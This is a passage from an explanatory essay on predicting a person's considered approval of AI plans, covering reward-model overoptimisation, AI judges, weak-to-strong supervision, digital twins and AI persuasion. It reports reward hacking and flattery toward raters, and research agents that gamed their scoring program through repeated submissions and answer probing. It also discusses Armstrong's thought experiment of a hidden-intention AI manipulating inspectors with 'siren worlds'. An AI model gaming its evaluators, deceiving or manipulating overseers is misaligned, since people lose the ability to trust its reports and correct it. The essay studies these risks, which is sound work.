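where a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b how fast overoptimisation eats into the gain. The slope is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b. At twice that distance, the whole gain has gone, and any more optimisation leaves the answers worse than those of the original model. The team chose this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to 60,000, where it still held. This makes it much more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

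With best-of-n, distance grows very slowly as n increases. If the peak came at the best of 1,000 answers, the gain would vanish only at the best of about 50 billion. Reinforcement learning can go much further, and the team found that it follows a different curve, R(d) = d(a − b log d). It also needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

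Larger reward models held up better, because b fell smoothly as they grew. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters had less to gain from training against the proxy than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. This is surprising, because a more capable system might be expected to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

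The usual penalty on KL divergence did no better here than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. If developers divide the same total distance d into k stages and use fresh labels to train a new reward model at each, the curve for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same throughout. The retraining would not reduce the losses from ordinary noise.

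### What later work changed

Some newer methods adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model for a search to exploit, but they can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

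Gao and colleagues had no neat law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The data term grows discouragingly slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41 per cent, and doubling it would take a trillion. The formula also implies that the limit K should grow in step with log M. A tighter limit wastes some of the data, while a looser one risks optimising for the reward model's mistakes.

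The paper derives the law from a mathematical model in which the quality of each answer is independent of the rest. M comparisons can mention at most 2M different answers, and in this model they provide no information about any others. A system can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the best of n draws from a bell curve improves only with √(2 log n). Real reward models do learn things that carry over to new answers, so the proof alone would be weak evidence about them.

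The experiments give the law better support. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then tested best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The law fitted the results closely, and the trend held even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, growth with log M fitted almost as well as growth with the square root of log M, so the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Like the 2022 study, this one used no human preferences, which the team leaves for future work.

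They also report that combining several reward models helps, as does marking down answers whose scores are uncertain. Both remedies resemble Cohen's conservative imitator and share its weakness when all the models make the same mistake. Earlier research found that combining reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it.

### How well current predictions match people

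Malik and colleagues tested more than 100 reward models on choosing the one correct answer out of four, where guessing would score 25 per cent. A small part of the test used questions with several right answers and was scored differently. The best model averaged 84.1 per cent. It scored 96.7 per cent on safety but only 66.3 per cent on whether an answer had followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. Most of the questions have checkable answers, so the scores measure how well the models spot errors more than how well they predict taste.

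A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good results in training, so developers can't simply pick the top scorer. The original RewardBench test was a useful guide when reward models were weaker, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher scores on it went with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that their new test predicts best-of-n results well, but RLHF results could still drop sharply if the reward model and the language model came from different families.

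Many developers now use an *AI judge* instead, a general language model that compares or grades answers according to written instructions. How well these judges match people depends heavily on the question. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a judge made 941 narrow decisions about whether an AI agent had followed a procedure, and it disagreed with a person on about 3.5 per cent of them. Two runs of the same judge disagreed almost as often. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers into three clearly defined categories and agreed with human annotators in 90 to 93 per cent of cases.

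Agreement is much lower on open questions of preference. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), which concerns user interface design, GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human votes and GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Human experts reached 0.72 with one another. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) asked AI judges which of two models' outputs experts would prefer overall. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with the expert majority half the time, for a kappa of 0.08, and a majority vote of three judges agreed 69 per cent of the time. That comparison covered only 100 samples, and newer models have since superseded the judges.

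Some of the shortfall arises because people disagree with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) cites earlier work in which two human judges chose the same winner about 81 per cent of the time when neither declared a tie. A predictor that knows only what people in general like should not be expected to predict one person's choices much better than that. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, but each correlated only weakly with the average human score. On comprehensiveness, agreement among the humans was close to zero, so there was hardly a human standard for the AI judges to match. The study does show that consistency among judges does not prove that they track human opinion.

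The most relevant result for Hugh may be from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where a judge given written criteria for a particular person favoured the same answer as human annotators in 97.5 per cent of 2,830 pairs. But the annotators used the same criteria, and the pairs were easy, with the better answers averaging 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The result suggests that an AI can apply Hugh's standards once somebody has written them down, but nobody had written down that he would want his sister consulted.

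Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with answers from 100 people. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

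k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2, and no number of similar judges could get past 2.6. A test on preferences between pairs of answers gave 2.0. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Most of the nine are now old, but the result is a warning against treating unanimous AI approval as if nine people had checked.

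### Pleasing the rater

People can be mistaken, and a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will reward whatever misleads them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of overoptimisation, giving the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They say their results don't capture this problem. The gold model's scores defined the truth in their overoptimisation experiments, so they could not be wrong.

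Language models usually exploit reward models through style. Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, describes models that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers, which score well without being more helpful. The training run looks healthy because the reward keeps climbing, even as scores on other evaluations peak and then decline. This kind of flattery could become extreme. For example, training for the approval of the Claude users who had come to believe conspiracy theories would produce more conversations like theirs.

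More comparisons would not fix this. If people reliably mistake confidence for accuracy, a larger dataset teaches the reward model that mistake more precisely.

AI judges also make mistakes. In the interface study, GPT-5.4 initially approved 43 per cent of the cases that people had rejected. The AI judges in the co-scientist study were instead stricter than the experts about whether an output met the criteria. Training against a lenient judge can reward poor work, and a system trained against a strict judge may learn to satisfy the wording of the criteria.

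Helping the raters is an obvious remedy. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two attempts from his time at OpenAI. In one, the team trained a critic model to point out bugs in code. The critic became better at finding bugs that people had planted. But when people used it to tell working programs from faulty ones, their improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

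The other attempt used school mathematics problems, which people had 45 seconds to check. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people became worse at telling its correct solutions from its wrong ones, even though nothing in that training rewarded deception. The team then trained the model to convince a small checking model as well, while a rival model produced wrong solutions meant to pass as right. People then judged the model's solutions more accurately and more quickly, but it solved noticeably fewer problems than it could have. So it seems possible to train a model to give answers that people can check, if some loss of capability is acceptable.

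### Learning from a weaker labeller

If raters make mistakes, a reward model that only copies them is of limited use for judging work beyond their understanding. The hope is that a capable model already knows a good deal about what makes an answer good, so that imperfect labels only have to indicate which of the things it knows people are asking about. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by having a small model play the part of the people:

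1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on those flawed labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling.

Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

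PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 61 per cent, and the same student model trained on correct labels 70 per cent, the PGR is 0.1. It would be 0 if the student only matched its supervisor and 1 if the student reached 70 per cent.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2. Changing the training so that GPT-4 could keep its own confident answers when they contradicted the labels raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Results on chess puzzles were mixed.

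Results were much worse for reward modelling, which here meant predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. The student usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when it was not much larger than its supervisor. Training it first on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added between 10 and 20 percentage points. The team reached 30 to 40 per cent only by also stopping the training at the best moment, which they call cheating because finding that moment requires correct labels.

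The timing mattered because the student gradually learned its supervisor's mistakes. When the two models differed greatly in size, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. The same concern applied to the reporter in the diamond example. Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size helped with chess but made no difference to reward modelling.

Leike, who worked on the project, took the reward-modelling result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale to systems more capable than their raters. He added that in 2024 people could usually still tell a good answer from a bad one, and that the argument is only an analogy because people are not small models. Burns and colleagues point out that the analogy could be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, which makes it easier for them to copy human mistakes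 than it was for GPT-4 to copy a small model's mistakes. The strong models had also read a lot of human writing relevant to the tasks, whereas nobody will have written down what only a superhuman system knows.

### An automated attempt in 2026

Three years later, Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The main task was again to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. A model with half a billion parameters supplied the labels, and one with 4 billion learned from them. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

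One of their methods, which scored 0.93, shows how this is possible. Without using any labels, it searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate better answers from worse ones. It gives most weight to the examples where this pattern and the weak labels agree. Then it adjusts the strong model until it chooses between two answers confidently and makes the same choice when their order is swapped. Most of the knowledge comes from the strong model, as Burns and colleagues had hoped, and the weak labels help guide it.

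The 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the program that scored them, so they were partly selecting methods that happened to suit the test. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, they bypassed both models by running the code. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They illustrate the selection effect because the agents were searching for a high PGR and found ways to get one that had nothing to do with supervision.

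After some tuning, the best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another transferred only to mathematics. The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method, which had scored 0.78 in the earlier tests, improved the result by half a point, which is within the range of chance. The team suspects it had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's preferences.

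### When the predictor is stronger than the people who labelled its data

Together, the two projects show that a predictor can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, so the mistakes in Hugh's old ratings don't have to limit a system that learns from them. In reward modelling, however, simple training recovered little of the gap, and the methods that recovered more were chosen using correct labels from datasets that people had already labelled. Where the predictor's judgement is better than anyone's, nobody can supply the correct labels needed to calculate a PGR, and when the predictor contradicts its labellers, they can't easily tell an improvement from an error.

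Kohli cites a proof that limits how much AI judges can help fill the gap. When a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. If measuring a predictor's accuracy would take 1,000 of Hugh's afternoons, it would still take at least 500 with the help of an equally capable AI judge.

A high PGR would not by itself make the predictor safe to optimise against. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy on existing answers and left open whether such a reward model would withstand reinforcement learning.

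## Language models that simulate particular people

A reward model learns what raters in general prefer, which may not be what Hugh prefers. Another approach is to give a general language model a lot of information about Hugh and ask it to answer as he would. Researchers call the result a simulated respondent or, when it stands for one real person, a *digital twin*. They mostly want these simulations for cheap surveys and experiments, so their tests seldom include questions as demanding as whether to sell the house.

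Whether a model is useful for predicting approval depends on what it can predict. It could estimate what share of people like Hugh would sell an inherited house, which is a group average. It could predict which box Hugh would tick in a survey about inheritance, which is a routine answer. Or it could predict what he would conclude about this buyer's offer after thinking about it for an afternoon. Approval prediction needs this last kind, a considered answer to a new question, and a model can be good at the first two kinds of prediction but bad at the third.

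### Group averages

Current models predict group averages well. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of predicted respondents who would have to change their answer for the prediction to match the real survey. On new questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an error of 3.3 per cent after seeing a few examples. But the baseline of using the national figure for every group also does well, with an error of 5.6 per cent on another set of questions, compared with 4.5 per cent for the paper's own small system.

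An accurate average is of little use for predicting what one person will do. If 70 per cent of people like Hugh would sell, a model that always predicts a sale is right about 70 per cent of them but never identifies anyone who would refuse.

### A thousand interviews

The best-known attempt to predict individuals is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford. The researchers recruited 1,052 people to represent the United States by age, gender, race, region, education and political ideology. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on current issues. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added follow-up questions. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that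 person.

The participants and their simulations then took the same tests. These included 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, as well as a personality questionnaire, five economic games played for money and five published experiments. Participants took them again two weeks later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The main score allows for this:

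normalised accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves two weeks later)

On the General Social Survey, the model matched people's answers 68.85 per cent of the time, while the same people matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of about 0.85.

A model could get most of the way to 85 per cent without the interviews. Random guessing would be right 27 per cent of the time, for a normalised score of 0.33, and a model told only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71. The interviews closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 1.

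A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which matched 69.4 per cent of participants' answers when given only their interviews. Two years of progress in language models therefore seem to have made little difference, although the two versions may not score exactly the same questions. Adding participants' survey answers raised accuracy by about three points. Park and colleagues also found that the interview transcripts contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably has to rely on general information about people.

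The results from the economic games are more worrying for approval prediction, because participants had money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' choices were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, whatever information they had. Predicting the average choice for every participant was off by 0.28, and participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulations played too much like people trying to maximise their earnings, and the interviews did not correct this. If Hugh's twin had the same fault, it would accept a good price too readily and give too little weight to his sister.

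### The twins in new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a harder test to an existing set of digital twins, each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test on held-out questions, the twins had been 88 per cent as accurate at predicting people's answers as people were at repeating them. The team invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. They and their twins answered the same questions, which covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a job.

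The team measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

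| What the model knows about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy was about 75 per cent, but a model given no information about the person did nearly as well. The 500 answers added no significant accuracy beyond demographics. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often stayed close to the answers people in general would give.

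Park and colleagues' original study reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone accepts and which nearly everyone rejects, even if it can't distinguish one person from another.

The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin is therefore most likely to be wrong about people with unusual views. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics. An agent that relied on a less accurate twin would serve that person worse, and the person might have no way of noticing.

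Some of the twins' errors were systematic. Their answers were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and described targeted online advertising as less intrusive. The twins were also less accurate on questions where one answer looks more socially acceptable. An AI system that used such a twin to predict approval of its own actions would probably overestimate that approval.

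These twins ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the best correlation, 0.23.

Park and colleagues' revised study is more encouraging. Simulations built from interviews and surveys together agreed with the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time, and with a simulation of nobody in particular 64 per cent of the time. Simulations built from demographics alone agreed with the person 61 per cent of the time and with the simulation of nobody in particular 75 per cent of the time. The results probably differ from Peng and colleagues' in large part because the questions were different. The General Social Survey covers subjects that often come up in people's interviews and earlier answers, while many of the 19 new studies used unfamiliar material. An agent's unusual proposals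 are more like the material in the new studies.

### Centaur

Training a language model on many people's choices can also improve its simulations. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. They called the result Centaur. Psych-101 contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, mostly in tasks about learning and decision-making, such as working out which of two slot machines pays better.

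The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They scored it as in retrodiction, but averaged over choices and with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised models from psychology 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

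Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data. It kept its lead when they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and when a task had three options instead of two. It also outperformed Llama in logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data, and did well on six further tasks, including one on moral decisions.

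However, Centaur usually sees a participant's earlier choices in the same session before it predicts the next one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in those choices. For example, someone who has just pressed the left button several times may be likely to press it again, whatever the task is. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the critics removed the task description, but it did worse than them in some tasks when the critics removed the earlier choices instead.

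*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on four tasks. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of them when it was given only people's choices. The researchers also replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, and Centaur still predicted what people had actually chosen. They take this as a failure to follow instructions, but it may be a reasonable prediction, since the record showed people ignoring the order. Centaur did predict better with the original instructions, so it was not relying on the choices alone.

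Other critics object that the model is a poor theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's. Hugh could accept this if the predictions were right. But if the model reaches its answers very differently from him, he has less reason to expect them to stay right on questions unlike those in the tests.

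The reliance on sequences is a more direct problem for him, because he has never sold a house before and so has made no series of similar choices for the model to continue. Binz and colleagues also say that Psych-101 mostly lacks information about individual differences, such as age and personality. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than the ones built on GPT, possibly because Centaur's underlying Llama model was weaker.

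### Moral judgements and permission for an AI to act

A model can appear to understand people's moral judgements because it has seen the questions before. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that language models' moral ratings match people's on a set of 30 scenarios, but slight changes to the wording made the match much worse. People thought it far less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two campaigns about the same. Newer models may well get this example right, but the result still shows why a test on familiar dilemmas can overstate how well a model will do on an unfamiliar one.

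Research on privacy is more closely related to approval of an AI's actions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) collected the answers of 1,000 people from five studies of data sharing with AI systems, one of which asked what an AI agent should have permission to do. Nine models predicted each person's answers from some or all of their demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with a little over 20 per cent for random guessing. Larger models and more reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

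People's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to their answers. In one of the five studies, a participant who disliked giving personal information to online companies also reported often sharing identifying details with a chatbot. Hugh's twin could mispredict him in the same way if it relied on his own description of his principles. The people with the most experience of AI, who are presumably the most likely to use an agent, were also the hardest to predict.

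Flemings and Annavaram deliberately did not show the models any earlier decisions of the same kind, so a system with Hugh's record might do better. In *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) trained a model on such decisions to predict which of a personal agent's requests a user would authorise. Its design links each narrow request to the broader one above it. For example, if it predicts that Hugh would refuse access to his email, it can't also predict that he would let the agent read his attachments. They report strong results on simulated data, AI-generated profiles and real users' decisions, with no such contradictions. But consistent predictions can still all be wrong, and letting an agent read an email is a much more routine decision than selling a house.

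Few people seem ready to delegate more than that. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 14 of 16 users said they would let a model decide whether to ask for their consent, but only when the stakes were low, and one would not allow it at all. The system in that study applied limits that users had already approved instead of predicting new answers, which let it handle 41.9 per cent of the agent's requests without asking again.

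### Why the considered answer is hardest to score

All these tests used answers that people could give fairly quickly. The people simulated by Peng and colleagues' twins took 145 minutes on average to answer more than 500 questions, or about 17 seconds per question. Hugh's approval is supposed to be what he says after thinking for an afternoon.

One obstacle is the time needed to collect considered answers. At one afternoon per answer, asking 1,052 people 177 questions each would take more than 186,000 afternoons. Researchers could ask each person a single question instead, but that would only show how well a method works on average. To learn how well it works for Hugh, they would still need him to spend many afternoons judging plans.

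Another problem is that people remember their answers. Normalised accuracy requires Hugh to answer each question twice, but if he spent an afternoon thinking about a question, he will remember his conclusion two weeks later and probably repeat it. This would make him look more consistent than he would be if he thought it through afresh. The researchers also need questions that are new to both the model and the person. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong preference for the default option in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the published result was in the model's training data.

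A model could also score well overall but fail in the cases that matter. Suppose researchers ask 300 people for an immediate answer to an unfamiliar dilemma, then for another after an afternoon's thought, and 240 give the same answer both times. A model that predicts each person's immediate answer would match their considered answer 80 per cent of the time, but it would be wrong about all 60 people who changed their minds. Those 60 are the reason for predicting considered approval, so the researchers should report how well a model identifies them, separately from its overall accuracy.

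### When there is no single right answer

A person's inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose Hugh would approve of a plan on nine afternoons out of ten, depending on his mood. A model that always predicts approval is right 90 per cent of the time, and no model can do better unless it can predict his mood.

Two of Hugh's own afternoons would agree less often than that, with probability

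0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

The best possible model therefore has a normalised accuracy of 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.1. A score of 1 means that the model matches Hugh as often as he matches himself, which is not the same as the limit of what anyone could predict. If people's answers to yes-or-no questions agreed 81.25 per cent of the time, the limit would lie between 81.25 and about 89.5 per cent. It would be at the low end if people tossed a coin on some questions and never wavered on the rest, and at the high end if they were slightly unsteady on all of them. (Most survey questions have more than two answers, so these numbers only illustrate the point.)

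People are least consistent on hard moral questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, such as number of dependent children and years spent waiting. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Simple models also predicted the choices of less consistent people less accurately.

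Some of these changes may reflect better judgement. Keswani and colleagues found signs that certain people came to rely on fewer considerations over time, while others varied more or less at random. They ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these. The AI should predict Hugh's later answer if he changed his mind because he remembered his sister, but not if he changed it because he was tired. It can't tell which happened from his choices alone.

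Even irrelevant surroundings might affect Hugh's answer. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes older experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics dispute some of these findings. If such effects are real, "what Hugh would say after an afternoon's thought" is not a single answer, because the phrase leaves out details of the afternoon that could change what he says.

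In such cases, a good predictor should give a probability. If Hugh would approve of the sale on 55 afternoons in 100, the right prediction is 0.55 rather than a confident yes, even if he happens to approve on the day. Checking such probabilities takes many cases. If Hugh spent an afternoon on each of 100 plans that the model had rated at 0.7, he would approve of about 70, give or take nine by chance, so even 100 afternoons would not be enough to distinguish a true rate of 0.7 from 0.65.

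The designers also need to fix the conditions for predicting Hugh's answer before the system proposes a plan. If Hugh tends to say yes on Friday evenings and no on Sunday afternoons, a system that can choose the conditions can get approval for almost anything on which he wavers. For close decisions that Hugh can't undo, the system should ask him. He might have answered differently at another time, but he would be making the decision himself.

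## When the predictor is superintelligent

Suppose the predictor is superintelligent, which means far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly every kind of thinking. It predicts almost perfectly what Hugh would say after his afternoon, even about plans unlike anything in his record. When his answer could go either way, it gives the right probability for each answer.

The rating on Hugh's screen can still differ from how good the plan would really be for him:

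reported rating − true quality = (reported rating − best forecast) + (best forecast − Hugh's answer) + (Hugh's answer − true quality)

A more capable predictor reduces the middle term, the error that comes from ignorance about Hugh. Tests of simulated respondents mostly measure this error, so removing it would be a big improvement.

The last term stays as large as before. After an afternoon's thought, Hugh would refuse to sell the house, because he doesn't know about the waste depot. Even if the predictor has read about the depot in the council's papers, the correct forecast of what Hugh would say is still a refusal. The term for the gap between the report and the best forecast doesn't shrink automatically either. A system can work out the right answer and report a different one if training rewarded some other output.

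In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen proposed a design in which a human operator's limits matter a great deal. The operator sits in a sealed room with an AI and rewards its answers, and the AI aims only for the reward it gets before the operator leaves. A commenter, Wei Dai, asked what would happen if an operator with worrying symptoms asked whether to seek emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the AI has a reason to answer no, because the rewards stop when the operator leaves.

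Christiano objected that such a system gives answers that look good to a human, which may not be good answers. Someone who relied on it would fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions. Cohen suggested rewarding the AI for answers that help the operator predict events outside the room, and checking those predictions later. But he saw that under a simple scoring rule, an AI asked which drug to develop might instead advise the operator to predict that every drug will fail, since most do.

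### A search through everything Hugh might approve of

With a perfect predictor, the plan with the highest predicted rating is the one Hugh would really rate highest. Prediction errors no longer affect which plan is selected, but the search can still select a plan because Hugh would mistakenly rate it too highly.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, described the danger in 2014 with a thought experiment about *siren worlds*. In it, an evil AI has hidden its intentions. Its builders allow it only to design possible future worlds and show them to human inspectors, who choose one to bring about. The AI has to do this honestly, but it can choose which worlds to show. So it designs a siren world, which looks irresistible to the inspectors but contains terrible suffering in places they won't look. There are many such places, because a whole world is far more complicated than any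 method of inspecting it.

Armstrong expects the AI to fill the siren world with coloured flashes if a series of them could hack a human mind. Subtler manipulation could also work. In his example, the siren world looks strange and wrong at first, but intriguing enough to inspect more closely. Every doubt the inspector follows up turns into an insight about what makes life good. A plan for Hugh's house could likewise worry him at first. He would investigate each worry and find a satisfying answer, apparently by his own efforts, and by evening he would feel surer of the plan than of anything he had decided in years.

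The argument holds without the evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible worlds will eventually find them, even if everyone who wrote the search meant well.

Good worlds may outnumber sirens, because it is easier for a world to be good than to be bad and hide it. Armstrong allows for this, but he expects the top-rated worlds to be bad in another way, as *marketing worlds* where everything serves to impress the inspector. He compares a world of free, happy people with a world of puppets whose controller can make them appear to feel anything. The puppets would score higher on any measure of apparent happiness, because happy people don't spend all their time showing it.

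The danger grows with the number of plans the AI searches. Suppose Hugh, the person whose approval the AI predicts, would rightly approve of one plan in 1,000, but one in a billion is a deceptive plan that he would rate above every honest one. If the AI considers 10,000 random plans, it will almost certainly find a good plan and no deceptive ones. If it considers 10 billion, it will almost certainly find a deceptive plan and choose it, because that plan has the highest predicted approval.

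| Plans searched | Chance of finding a good plan | Chance that the top-rated plan is a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |
| 10 billion | almost 100% | 99.995% |

A more accurate predictor would not change these numbers, because this one is already right about what Hugh would say. Searching fewer plans would change them, as would following Armstrong's suggestion to settle for a plan that is good enough. If the system takes the first plan that Hugh would approve of, the chance of a siren is about one in a million, however many plans there are to search.

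That protection assumes that plans come up at random. A superintelligent planner would construct them, and if it aimed for Hugh's approval, the first plan it produced could be a siren. Nobody knows how common sirens are, either. Armstrong's argument is a good case against unlimited searches for approval, but designers can't use it to determine what size of search is safe.

### How far a conversation can move a rating

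Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well current AI systems can change people's ratings. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

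| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Even so, the AI systems had a larger effect. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

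In a fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

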